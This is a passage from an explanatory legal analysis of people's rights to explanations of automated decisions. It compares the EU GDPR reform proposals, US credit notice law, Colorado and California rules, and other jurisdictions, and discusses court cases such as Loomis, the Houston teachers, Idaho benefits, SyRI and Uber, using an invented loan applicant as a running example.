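### The proposal to change the GDPR

The GDPR rights may also change. When the Commission proposed its amendments to the AI Act in November 2025, it also proposed a law that would revise the GDPR and other data rules. Rijo (2026) reports in *Explaining Digital Omnibus* that the package is supposed to save 5 billion euros by 2029.

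The Commission's draft would replace the opening of Article 22, which gives people a right not to be subject to automated decisions, with a list of conditions under which organisations may make them. It also specifies that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. The applicant could therefore no longer argue that the bank doesn't need to automate its refusals because loan officers could handle them. She would keep the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision.

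Another change would let organisations refuse an access request, or charge for it, if the person abused the right of access for purposes other than protecting her data. This would depart from a 2023 judgment in which the Court of Justice held that a patient could demand a free copy of his medical records even to prepare a claim against his dentist. The loan applicant would have a good answer to an accusation of abuse, because she wants the explanation to use rights that the GDPR gives her. A rejected job applicant collecting evidence for a discrimination claim might have more trouble.

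The proposal has not become law, so Articles 15 and 22 still apply unchanged. On 21 October, the member states agreed on their negotiating position, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the states want to keep the GDPR's definition of personal data. The definition matters because the right of access covers only personal data. Kowalski wrote in August that the European Parliament was still waiting for a committee decision. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, a website that rates the amendments by their effect on privacy.

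The Council's work has drawn criticism from both sides. The Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, complained that the Council was retreating from simplification. After the October agreement, Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, said the position weakened data protection and released personal data for AI training. The privacy group noyb, in *AI* (2026), also objected to what it called massive loopholes for AI. The public argument has focused on training data, but the wording of Article 22 and the limits on access requests could matter more to someone who has been refused a bank loan.

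## What must a person be told in the United States and other countries?

The United States has no federal law that gives people a general right to an explanation of an automated decision, but it has a narrower rule for credit. In 1976, Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which bans discrimination in lending, to require lenders to give reasons when they turn people down. The rule applies whether a loan officer, a printed scorecard or a neural network made the decision, so American applicants don't face the European argument over whether a decision was "solely" automated.

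### The adverse action notice

When a lender refuses credit or worsens its terms, it must send the person an adverse action notice. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, normally gives the lender 30 days from receiving a complete application to send it. The lender can state its reasons in the notice or tell the applicant that she has 60 days to ask for them.

A lender's reasons for denying credit must be specific and must be the principal ones. Regulation B expressly bars a lender from saying only that the applicant did not meet its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. According to the official commentary on the regulation, a list of more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant, but the lender may not leave out a principal reason. This applies even if the applicant can't see what the factor, such as the age of a car, has to do with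 repaying a loan.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) adds duties if the lender relied on a report from a credit bureau. The lender must name the bureau, explain that the bureau did not make the decision, and tell the applicant that she can get a free copy of the report and dispute any errors in it. If the lender used a credit score, it must disclose the score and the key factors behind it. Employers, landlords and insurers who act on such reports must give similar notices. An employer must also give a job applicant a copy of the report before rejecting her because of it.

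Suppose the invented bank were American and counted income in dollars. This notice would break the law:

"We cannot approve your loan because you did not reach the minimum score under our credit policy."

This one would probably comply:

"We cannot approve your loan. The principal reasons are missed payments on your credit record and insufficient income. We used a report from Example Credit Bureau, which did not make this decision and cannot tell you why we made it. You can get a free copy of the report from the bureau within 60 days and dispute any errors in it."

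The bank would add the bureau's contact details, any credit score it used, a standard paragraph on discrimination, and the name of the federal agency that enforces the bank's compliance with the Act.

The applicant could still miss the clerical error, because she did miss one payment and "missed payments" looks correct to her. The commentary does not require a lender to explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so the bank need not mention that it counted two missed payments, that it deducted 20 points for them or that she needed 60. If the wrong entry came from the credit bureau, the free report will show it, and the bureau normally has 30 days to investigate if she disputes it. If a clerk at the bank made the mistake, the report won't show it, and neither federal law entitles her to see the bank's own file.

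Neither law requires the bank to reconsider its refusal once she has proved the error, so she would have to apply again. She can, however, sue over a defective notice. Under ECOA, an individual can claim her actual losses, up to 10,000 dollars in punitive damages, and legal costs.

### Choosing the principal reasons

A lender that uses a scoring system has to determine which factors were the principal reasons for its decision. The commentary accepts various methods and describes two. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for applicants who scored at or just above the minimum. Under either method, the principal reasons are the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average.

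The first method is much older than SHAP, but in the loan example it gives the same figures as SHAP does for unrelated features. The applicant scores 15 points below average on missed payments, 5 below on income, and 5 above on debt ratio. The bank should therefore list missed payments first and income second, and leave out her debt ratio.

The second method can reverse the order. Suppose applicants who just reach 60 points earn 42,000 dollars on average and have 1.6 missed payments and a debt ratio of 32 per cent. Compared with them, she is 12 points short on income and only 4 short on missed payments. Both lists are legitimate. But under the second method, a bank that counted only the largest shortfall as a principal reason would tell her about her income and leave the feature with the mistake out of the notice.

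### The withdrawn circulars

In a circular of May 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, concluded that a model's complexity is no defence for failing to explain a credit decision. Lenders may not use a technology for credit decisions if it prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. The circular also warned that lenders who rely on post-hoc explanations must be able to validate their accuracy.

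A second circular, in September 2023, addressed the bureau's sample form, which lists common reasons for refusal next to tick boxes. Some lenders were treating the list as complete. The bureau told them that they could not just tick the nearest box if the real reason was something else, and that they needed to give more detail when they relied on unusual data. For example, if a lender cut someone's credit limit because of where she shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender might have to name the type of business or the goods.

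On 12 May 2025, under new leadership, the bureau withdrew both circulars along with dozens of other guidance documents. It said it would issue guidance only when that guidance was necessary and reduced the burden of compliance.

The circulars only interpreted a duty that Congress had created, so withdrawing them did not change that duty. The Act still requires specific reasons and has no exception for complicated models. Much of the second circular is also in an appendix to Regulation B, under which lenders can't tick the closest listed reason if it was not the one they actually used. Lenders have lost the bureau's examples of how much detail is enough, and applicants have lost an official reading they could cite in a dispute. Courts and other regulators can still interpret the law the same way.

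The bureau's November 2025 plan to revise Regulation B mainly concerns liability for lending practices that have discriminatory effects without discriminatory intent. It would not change the notice of reasons. Colorado's May 2026 law on automated decisions still bases its rules for lenders on the federal notice.

### What reasons could not show about the Apple Card

In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that his new Apple Card had a credit limit twenty times his wife's, although the couple filed joint tax returns. Others, including Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, reported similar differences. Goldman Sachs, which issued the card, replied that it did not consider gender.

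In March 2021, New York's Department of Financial Services reported that it had examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state and found no evidence of unlawful discrimination. The bank could explain the credit limits people had complained about, citing factors such as credit scores, debts and income. Spouses who shared their finances often had different credit histories, for example because one was only an authorised user of the other's card. But the department criticised the bank's customer service and lack of transparency.

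Prompt explanations of low credit limits might have settled many of the individual Apple Card complaints, but federal law probably did not require the bank to give them. A low limit on a new card counts as adverse action, which requires notice, only if the bank refuses an amount the customer requested. The bank had approved these customers, and they had not requested a specific limit.

Cickovic and Serafino point out that feature attribution methods struggle with suspected discrimination when women appear to get lower credit limits than similar men although gender is not an input. A bank can truthfully tell a woman that her short credit history lowered her limit, but she can't tell from this whether the model's use of credit history puts women in general at a disadvantage. To find out, the department had to compare the results of many men and women, which no single customer could have done.

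### California and Colorado

Federal law gives most other Americans no comparable notice when an automated decision goes against them. For example, the FCRA does not require an employer to give an applicant reasons for rejecting her if it used only its own software and her application form. People have sometimes gone to court over secret algorithms, mainly those used by public agencies. From 1 January 2027, two states will give people who face automated decisions rights that do not depend on a credit report.

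California's rules are regulations under its privacy law, the California Consumer Privacy Act. Colorado's are in a statute, *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which the governor signed on 14 May. It replaced a 2024 law that never took effect. Davis Polk, a law firm, describes the new Act as decidedly narrower because it drops the old law's impact assessments, risk-management programmes and duty of reasonable care, and concentrates on disclosure.

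The table draws mainly on Zweifel-Keegan's comparison in *A view from DC* (2026) and the Colorado General Assembly's official summary of the Act, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

| | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Businesses above certain thresholds, such as about 28 million dollars in annual revenue | Organisations of any size that do business in the state, including non-profits |
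| Which systems | Those that make a decision without meaningful human involvement | Those whose output is more than a minimal factor and affects the outcome |
| Which decisions | Lending, housing, education, employment and health care | The same, plus insurance, essential government services and benefits |
| Notice before use | How the system works, which data affect its output, what humans do and how to opt out | That the organisation uses such a system and how to learn more |
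| Explanation afterwards | On request: how the system used the person's data, what its output was and how the business used it | Within 30 days of an adverse outcome, without a request: the decision, the system's role and the person's rights |
| Correction | Only the general right under the privacy law | Inaccurate data used in the decision, but not opinions, predictions or scores |
| Human review | An appeal to someone who can overturn the decision, unless the business offers an opt-out or an exception applies | Review and reconsideration, as far as commercially reasonable |
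| Enforcement | The state's privacy agency and attorney general | The attorney general, who until 2030 must allow 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed |

The second row makes a large difference to which decisions are covered. If a loan officer understands the score, weighs it with other evidence and has the authority to decide differently, California's rules do not apply, but Colorado's still do if the score made a real difference to the decision. CCIA (2026), which represents technology companies, objected that Colorado's threshold was much lower than California's and asked the attorney general to raise it. The lower threshold helps applicants because a company can't escape the Act by adding an employee to a process that software largely determines.

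California's list of decisions includes lending, but a loan applicant would benefit little because the state's privacy law exempts personal information that financial firms handle under a federal privacy statute, the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act. The exemption covers most of the information a bank has about a borrower. A rejected job applicant or tenant is more likely to benefit. However, Zweifel-Keegan notes that an employer need not offer an opt-out or an appeal if it uses the software solely to assess whether candidates can do the job, and the software works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination.

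### What Colorado's explanation would contain

The Colorado statute requires a plain-language description of the decision and the system's role in it. It does not list reasons among the things a person must be told. It leaves the details to the attorney general, who must adopt rules by 1 January 2027.

The first draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), came out on 11 August and did require reasons. As under Regulation B, companies had to give specific principal reasons and could not just refer to internal standards. The draft went further than Regulation B. If a company acted on an inference about someone, such as her likely socioeconomic status, it had to identify the inference and the data behind it. It also had to tell her any risk score it acted on and any single fact that led to automatic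 refusal.

The draft also stated that a company does not comply if it can't accurately explain the principal reasons why its system influenced the decision. The federal bureau took a similar position on credit in 2022 and abandoned it in 2025, and the draft extends it to jobs, housing and insurance. The requirement could be hard to meet. Seyfarth's *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules for Its AI and Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026) warns that deployers may need explanations for each decision, which their software vendors don't currently supply.

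For loans, the draft left the reasons to federal law. A bank that had sent an ECOA notice would only have to add how the applicant could learn more about the system, correct her data and ask for a human review. She would gain more from these additions than from a better list of reasons. Assuming that no exemption covered the bank, her case would go roughly like this under the August draft:

1. She asks for her data, and the bank has 45 days to provide every item it used, including the score of 50.
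2. She sees two missed payments and disputes one. If the bank did not get this entry from her and has no documents to support it, her word is enough.
3. She asks for reconsideration. The bank must repeat the decision with the corrected data, which gives her 60 points, and tell her the result.

The order of the loan applicant's requests matters. In the draft's example, a shop refuses a customer a store credit card, and she asks for a human review. The reviewer finds that the software worked properly and that her credit score was too low. He may confirm the refusal without looking at the underlying evidence. The loan applicant could lose in the same way if she asked for a review without mentioning the mistake, because the bank's software also worked properly but used the wrong number.

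### The fight over the October draft

The attorney general's office published a revised draft on 6 October, 20 days before the public hearing. Crenshaw (2026) set out the objections of the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business federation. He welcomed several changes but argued that the draft still went beyond the statute.

One dispute is over when the rules apply. The draft presumes that a system influenced a decision if its output was about the person, the decision maker saw it and the outcome was consistent with it. Crenshaw objects that this confuses correlation with causation, since a careful loan officer may reach the same conclusion as the software on her own. He is right that agreement alone doesn't prove influence, but the bank can rebut the presumption, for example by showing that the officer independently reviewed substantial information. The applicant cannot know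 what the officer relied on, so it makes sense to ask the bank for the evidence.

The draft would also require companies to name their data sources, including specific data brokers, courts, schools and employers. The Chamber wants companies to disclose categories instead, such as "consumer reporting agencies" or "public records". It argues that the word "categories" in the Act's phrase "types, categories, and sources" would be pointless if companies had to name every source. One could equally argue that "sources" must add something to "categories". Crenshaw makes a stronger, practical objection that a large company may be unable to trace data through a chain of brokers. As a fallback, he proposes naming only the source that supplied the data directly.

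That compromise would give the loan applicant most of what she needs. She needs the credit bureau's name, not just a category, to know where to send her dispute, and the FCRA already requires lenders to provide it. She would be worse off if the bureau had copied the error from another source, because the error might return with the next update.

The Chamber also wants answers to access requests to include the categories of data that went into a score, but not the final score. It argues that people could use scores to work out how a proprietary model operates or to commit fraud. One applicant could not reconstruct much of a model from her own 50 points, though a company that collected thousands of scores might. But without her score, the applicant can't check whether the bank's result matches its explanation.

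Business groups all objected that the timetable was too short. The draft keeps the start date of 1 January 2027, and in the covering letter the attorney general promises only to concentrate at first on "egregious and intentional violations". The Chamber asked for at least twelve months after publication of the final rules. AFSA (2026), an association of consumer lenders, had calculated in September that its members might have two months or less to comply, even if they just attached a Colorado page to the federal notice. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology and banking groups repeated the complaint at the hearing on 26 October.

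Consumer groups consider the draft too weak. The privacy organisation EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay called the rules a positive step in joint comments, but EPIC's lawyer Kara Williams testified that many of them would let deployers continue to avoid responsibility. In Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, graduate student Kerry Thornhill argues that a right to human review is of little use unless people can identify the grounds of the decision, and asks for records of what reviewers considered. The store card example supports this point, since a customer who doesn't know what went wrong is likely to get a review of the wrong thing.

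#### Could a court or Congress stop it?

Elon Musk's xAI challenged Colorado's 2024 law in court on 9 April 2026, and the US Justice Department joined the case weeks later, according to AI CERTs. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that the litigation continues and that enforcement is suspended. The suit challenged the law's anti-discrimination duties, which the legislature has since repealed, so it is unclear how much of it applies to the new Act, which covers notices and corrections. On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan still expected the new law to apply from 1 January.

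The Justice Department's involvement fits White House policy. In an executive order of December 2025, the president criticised Colorado's 2024 law by name and directed the department to challenge state AI laws. The order can't itself override a state statute, which only a court or Congress could do. If Congress displaced state rules on AI, the federal credit notice might again be the main protection.

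Even if the Colorado Act survives intact, the person affected can't sue under it, and the attorney general decides which cases to bring. The Act would give the loan applicant better rights than ECOA does, but only ECOA would let her sue the bank herself.

### Britain, South Korea and Quebec

Laws elsewhere differ in what triggers the duty to explain, what the explanation must contain and what the person can do next. This section compares three recent ones.

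| | Trigger | Content | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision | Human intervention, a chance to contest the decision, and complaint to the regulator |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Use of "high-impact" AI, including in loan screening and hiring | As far as technically feasible, the result, the main criteria behind it and an overview of the training data | Investigation and corrective orders by the ministry |
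| Quebec, private-sector privacy law | Any decision based exclusively on automated processing | On request: the data used, the reasons and the principal factors | Correction of data and a chance to put one's case to someone who can review the decision |

The British reform rewrote Britain's version of Article 22 of the GDPR. Since February 2026, companies there can generally rely on legal grounds for automated decisions beyond the three that the GDPR allows, including their legitimate interests, although decisions that use sensitive data remain restricted. In return, they must tell people about the decision and let them contest it. The Commission's proposal would move EU law in a similar direction.

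British residents also keep the right to request meaningful information about the logic of such decisions. It is uncertain how much that includes. The Court of Justice decided the Dun & Bradstreet case after Brexit, so British courts may consider its reasoning but don't have to follow it.

South Korea's Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, mainly regulates companies. They must tell users in advance that they are dealing with high-impact AI and prepare a plan for explaining its results "as far as technically feasible". The American circular of 2022 was stricter, since a lender that couldn't explain a model couldn't use it. The maximum fine under the Korean Act is 30 million won, about 20,000 dollars, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Individuals get more from South Korea's data protection law, which since March 2024 has let them demand an explanation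 of a fully automated decision, or refuse the decision if it seriously affects their rights.

Quebec's rule, which has applied since September 2023, comes closest to what the loan applicant needs because it gives her the data, the reasons and access to a reviewer in one procedure. It applies whether or not the decision is significant. The province's regulator can impose penalties of up to 10 million Canadian dollars or 2% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But the bank could avoid the rule by having a loan officer weigh the score before refusing her, whereas in the United States it would still have to send her its reasons.

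## Can a company or agency keep the reasons secret?

Institutions that refuse to explain a decision tend to argue that the method is a trade secret, that people would game the system if they knew how it worked, or that a human made the decision. American and Dutch courts have considered all three arguments, mostly in cases against public bodies.

### Trade secrets

A software firm may spend years developing a scoring model that a competitor could copy in an afternoon if it had the formula. If everyone scored by the model could demand the formula, the secret would soon be worthless, and firms would have less reason to build better models. The company or agency using the model may also have no formula to disclose, because it often buys only the results.

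#### A prison sentence in Wisconsin

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), Loomis challenged his sentence before the Wisconsin Supreme Court because it relied partly on COMPAS, the risk-scoring program. Prosecutors said he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. COMPAS rated him a high risk on all three of its scales, and the judge cited these ratings, Loomis's record and the seriousness of the crime in ruling out probation. The sentences added up to six years in prison and five under supervision.

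Northpointe, the developer, would not reveal how COMPAS weighs its factors. Loomis argued that he therefore couldn't check whether the judge had sentenced him on accurate information, as due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, requires. The court disagreed because Loomis had received the same report as the judge. It included 21 questions and answers about his history, such as his 12 previous arrests, and he could have disputed any wrong entry.

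The sentence stood, and the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017. But the Wisconsin court barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Reports containing the scores must also warn judges that the weights are secret and that some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.

Checking the answers would reveal a wrong number of arrests, but not whether COMPAS gave arrests the wrong weight. Secrecy also left unresolved whether COMPAS treated being male as a risk factor, as Loomis believed, or only compared men with other men, as the state said. The court approved the use of gender without establishing which was true.

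#### Teachers' jobs in Houston

*Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a case in the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas, concerned scores that could lead to teachers losing their jobs. The scores compared the progress of a teacher's students on standardised tests with the state average. A software company, SAS, calculated them and kept its code secret from both the teachers and the school district.

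Teachers received a general description of the method and a list of their students. The district conceded that the teachers could not reproduce their own scores. The teachers' expert could not either, despite having much more access to the code. The district never checked the scores itself, and it would not promptly correct one that it knew to be wrong. A correction meant paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change every other teacher's score.

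In May 2017 the Houston judge refused to dismiss the teachers' due process claim. He relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests. Their urine samples no longer existed, so they could not have them retested, and an appeal court held that a description of the laboratory's methods was no substitute for a retest. The Houston judge did not want to force SAS to reveal its code. He wrote that if an agency cannot combine a secret algorithm with due process, the remedy is to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact".

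The judge dismissed the teachers' other claims, including that the scores were too unreliable to use at all, because the constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". This left the teachers with a good case for checking the calculation, but not for demanding a better measure of teaching.

The district stopped using SAS's scores in 2016. Loewus (2017), in *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers’ Union Over Value-Added Scores*, reports that it settled with the union in October 2017. According to the American Federation of Teachers, the settlement in practice ended dismissals based on such scores in Houston, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

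#### Disability benefits in Idaho

Idaho pays for home care for adults with developmental disabilities. An assessor records each person's needs, and software calculates a yearly budget much as the invented bank calculates a score. For one woman, the software started with $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 because of her age and added $8,881.87 because of her living situation.

In 2011 the state cut some budgets, by as much as 42% according to the complaint quoted by Courthouse News Service. When people asked how it had calculated the new amounts, the state said this was a trade secret, according to the ACLU, the civil liberties organisation that represented them. They sued in 2012, and within weeks a judge ordered the state to disclose the formula.

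The formula turned out to be badly flawed. The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016) describes how the state planned to build it from 3,512 people's records but found so many errors and gaps that it could use only 733. State officials estimated that the software gave 10% to 15% of participants too little. Before the state abolished human review of budgets, 62% of reviewed budgets were increased. The court held that the unreliable formula arbitrarily deprived people of their benefits, and ordered the state to improve it and test it regularly.

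This is the best evidence in these cases against taking a secrecy claim on trust, since outsiders could hardly have found the errors without the formula. But disclosure did not produce a good replacement for the formula. An injunction restored the old budgets, and Willamette Law Online's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015) records that a federal appeal court upheld extending it to everyone in the programme. The state also agreed to let the public inspect its methods. Yet ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a case page last updated in November 2025, reports that the state still had no fair new system, although the court had appointed an official in 2024 to speed up the work.

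### Why a teacher can demand more than a loan applicant

The Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids states from taking a person's life, liberty or property without due process. Loomis stood to lose his liberty. The courts treated the teachers' contracts and the Idaho benefits as property.

American courts decide how much process someone is due by weighing what the person could lose, how likely the procedure is to make a mistake that another safeguard would prevent, and how much that safeguard would burden the government. The second factor weighs against secret formulas, because the people who could spot a mistake can't check for one.

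The amendment binds only government, so a private school could dismiss a teacher over the same score, and the invented bank could refuse a loan, without due process. A public body owes due process only to someone with a recognised interest at stake. The Houston opinion mentions a Tennessee case in which teachers who had missed out on bonuses had no such interest.

One reason for the difference is that people can usually switch banks but can't choose another state benefits office. In the United States, a private company's duty to explain has to come from a statute such as the credit notice law. The GDPR covers both companies and public bodies, so drivers in the Netherlands could use it against Uber and Ola.

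### Would people game the system?

The case for secrecy is strongest in fraud control, because publishing the exact discrepancies that trigger a tax inspection would tell fraudsters what to avoid. The Dutch government used this argument to defend SyRI, a system that linked up to 17 categories of data on residents to look for signs of benefit fraud, tax fraud and breaches of labour law. When SyRI flagged someone, the resulting "risk report" could stay on file for two years and lead to an investigation, but the law did not require anyone to tell the person. The government kept the warning signs, the scoring model and the data used in each project secret.

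The Hague District Court (2020) ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life. The court accepted that fraud was serious enough to justify some intrusion, but the government had withheld the model even from the judges, arguing that citizens might adapt their behaviour. The judges therefore could not confirm the government's claim that SyRI was a simple decision tree. They also could not tell whether the system was biased against poor people or immigrants, a particular concern because the government had used it only in "problem districts". The ruling left SyRI without a valid legal basis. The court did not require the government to publish every warning sign, and a government that had let the judges examine the model might have had a better chance of winning.

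A Dutch minister warned in 2018 that disclosure would help offenders adapt. AlgorithmWatch's *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned* argues that many of the factors were already known or easy to guess. It also discusses low water use, which might suggest that a claimant lives elsewhere but can equally result from frugality, using rainwater or a broken meter. A claimant with a broken meter can clear up the suspicion only if she knows that her low water use caused it.

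#### What an applicant could fake

Whether disclosure makes gaming easier depends on the feature. Suppose the invented bank publishes its formula. The applicant could borrow 6,000 euros from her brother, pay off her recorded debt and apply with a debt ratio of zero. That would add 10 points and get her the loan, although she would owe as much as before. She could also exaggerate her income if the bank didn't ask for payslips.

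Her payment record is much harder to fake because it comes from her lenders. She has to pay on time to improve it, which is what the bank wants. Publishing this part of the formula might even reduce defaults.

The bank can prevent some gaming by checking payslips and looking at debts over a year instead of on one day. It has a stronger reason to keep secret a feature that is easy to change and has no direct connection with repayment, such as the hour at which people apply. Applicants who knew about it would apply at the right hour. But this is also the sort of feature that a refused applicant would most want to challenge.

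None of this justifies hiding the number of missed payments on her file. Telling her that the bank has recorded two lets her correct a mistake without helping her manipulate an accurate record.

#### Does disclosure make predictions worse?

Computer scientists study this problem as "strategic classification". In the paper that gave the field its name, *Strategic Classification* (2016), Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues model an institution that publishes its rule and people who then change their features if doing so leaves them better off overall. An ordinary model can lose accuracy when people respond this way, but a developer can design a more resistant one by anticipating these changes.

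In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight tested a similar idea in Kenya with an app that paid people according to how they used their phones. Rules designed to resist manipulation outperformed standard ones. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021), Ghalme, Nair and colleagues show that secrecy makes people's responses harder to anticipate, because they have to guess the rule. Under some conditions, the institution then makes more errors than it would with a published rule.

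So disclosure can damage a model that wasn't designed to withstand it, but the damage is not inevitable. These studies rely on theory, simulations and small payments, and do not measure how disclosure would affect a real lender's losses. Experience with credit is mildly reassuring. American lenders have had to give applicants their principal reasons since the 1970s, and FICO publishes its rough weights, yet lenders still rely on credit scores. But neither practice reveals a full formula.

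### When the institution says a human decided

If a loan officer has carefully weighed a score against other evidence, an account of the software would not explain her decision, so the applicant needs her own reasons. An institution that says its officer decided this way may be right, but it also has a legal motive to say so, because the GDPR's right to an explanation is limited to solely automated decisions.

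At sentencing, the judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community. The judge later said that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court concluded that he had given the score little or no weight. The score may have made no difference, as the judge said, but nobody can test this.

The Houston district argued that a hearing officer could disregard a teacher's score. The judge replied that this "beggars belief", because the district wanted to remove 85% of the teachers rated ineffective based on their scores. Only 20% to 25% of those teachers left in each of three school years, so a low score did not by itself determine whether a teacher left. But the district had sent some teachers letters that cited their scores as a ground for dismissal, and those teachers clearly needed to be able to check their scores.

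#### Uber and Ola

Uber shut drivers out of its app for alleged fraud, and they lost their income from the platform. The drivers asked for an explanation under the GDPR, and Uber replied that its staff had reviewed the cases. On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected this defence. According to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), the court found the human review merely symbolic.

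*Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) analyses the three cases the court decided that day. Other requests concerned how Uber set fares and matched drivers with passengers. Ola's drivers asked about their "fraud probability score" and "earnings profile", among other things. Both companies invoked trade secrecy. The court held that withholding everything was neither necessary nor proportionate, because the companies could disclose part of the information and still protect their secrets. They had to name the factors behind a decision and give their weights "at an aggregate level", in enough detail for a driver to understand the reasons.

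The drivers won only in part, because the court rejected one driver's request and held that the right applies only to solely automated decisions. Metikoš objects that software can be crucial even when a human has the final word, and notes that Austria's data protection authority granted such a request in 2020. Article 86 of the AI Act, which was not in the Commission's original proposal, should close part of this gap once its start date is settled.

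Uber did not fully comply. In October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court ordered it to pay 584,000 euros in penalties, plus 4,000 euros for each further day, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* by ADCU, the drivers' union that helped bring the case. The penalties concerned two drivers, and Silicon Republic's *Uber fined for failing to explain AI firing of drivers* (2023) adds that the court found Uber's explanation to a third driver sufficient. A daily penalty makes delay expensive, and one could have helped the woman in the Dun & Bradstreet case when Vienna refused to enforce her ruling.

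Institutions could make their claims of human judgement easier to test by publishing how often staff depart from the software's result. Wisconsin's corrections department expects its staff to disagree with tools like COMPAS in about 10% of cases. A rate near zero would justify a closer look, though it would not prove that reviewers were approving results without checking them, since the software might usually be right.

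### Protecting a secret without refusing an answer

An institution with a real secret has other options besides publishing it and saying nothing.

| | Who sees the secret? | What can it uncover? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review by a judge or regulator | The court or authority | False or incomplete explanations | The reviewer may lack expertise, or facts that only the person knows |
| Expert access under confidentiality | The person's lawyer or expert | Errors in the formula, code or data | It is expensive, and partial access may not be enough |
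| Disclosure of the person's own data and result | Nobody outside | Wrong entries about the person | It leaves errors in the weights or calculation hidden |

In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the EU's highest court ruled that a company claiming trade secrecy must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the affected person may see. This works only if the company or agency hands over the material, which the Dutch government refused to do in the SyRI case.

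In the program at issue in the Idaho litigation, assessors used a booklet of about 20 pages to score people's abilities, such as dressing and eating. Its publisher feared that disclosure would reduce sales and let people prepare their answers. Participants could look at the questions and their own responses but could not copy them or use the booklet in an appeal. Yet assessors transferred scores by hand from page to page, and an error of a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars.

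The court ordered the state to let participants see what they needed and present it at their hearings. To protect the publisher, it suggested limiting access to the relevant pages and using a protective order, which restricts what people may do with the material. The state later considered a different assessment tool and tried to withhold its manual from participants. A judge ruled that denying access throughout the process, including appeals, "defies logic", according to ACLU of Idaho's *Federal Court Rules Against Idaho Medicaid Program* (2023). The state had to allow access or choose another tool.

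Expert access is too expensive for most individual disputes. By March 2016, the Idaho plaintiffs' legal fees totaled about $400,000, which the court ordered the state to pay. A person denied a small loan is unlikely to find a lawyer willing to risk not recovering such fees. Limited access can also be inadequate, as it was for the teachers' expert in Houston.

Giving people their own data and result is inexpensive and reveals little about the model, although the US Chamber of Commerce objects even to releasing scores. This information would be enough for the loan applicant to find the clerical error. But suppose the bank's software mistakenly deducted 20 points for each missed payment instead of 10. Every entry in her file could be correct, and she would have no way of knowing that her score of 30 was wrong. To find that mistake, she or someone acting for her would have to see the weights.

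## What does a person need to know to contest a decision?

The applicant can find a mistake in her file more easily than one in the weights the bank uses to score her, but she still needs the right details. Suppose the second missed payment in her file belongs to another woman with the same name, so her score should be 60.

Suppose a bank refuses a woman credit because its records show two missed payments, but she missed only one. Advice on recourse assumes the refusal was correct, so it won't lead her to the error. To contest the refusal, she has to compare the bank's records with what she knows. If the bank gives only "missed payments" as the reason, she can't see the error, but she can if it tells her that it recorded two. The date of each payment and the name of the lender would help even more, since they would show her which one isn't hers and who can confirm it.

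Thornhill, writing for Contestability, gives a similar example from hiring. A rejected applicant who learns only that the employer considered "employment information" has nothing to investigate. If she learns that the employer counted four months of relevant experience and required twelve, she can dispute the count, how the employer applied the requirement, or the employer's conclusion.

### When is a decision wrong?

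Freiesleben and colleagues define two ways in which a decision can be wrong. A bank wants to lend to people who will repay. If y is 1 for someone who would repay and 0 for someone who would not, the "normatively correct" decision is:

d* = y

"Normative" refers here to the bank's own aim, whether or not that aim is morally good. The bank can't observe y in advance, so it has to rely on features. Let p(x) be the true probability that someone with features x repays, and τ the threshold the bank has chosen. The "epistemically correct" decision is the one that the features support:

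d(x) = 1 if p(x) > τ, otherwise 0

The bank's actual decision can differ from this because the bank doesn't know p or x and instead uses a model's estimate of p and the values on file for x.

Suppose 80% of people who score 60 repay, 70% of people who score 50 do, and the bank lends only when the probability of repayment is above 79%. The applicant's refusal is epistemically wrong because her true features give her an 80% probability of repaying. It could still be normatively correct if she would have lost her job and defaulted. Refusals are also commonly epistemically correct but normatively wrong. Of ten people whose true score is 50, seven would have repaid, so refusing all ten makes this kind of error in seven cases.

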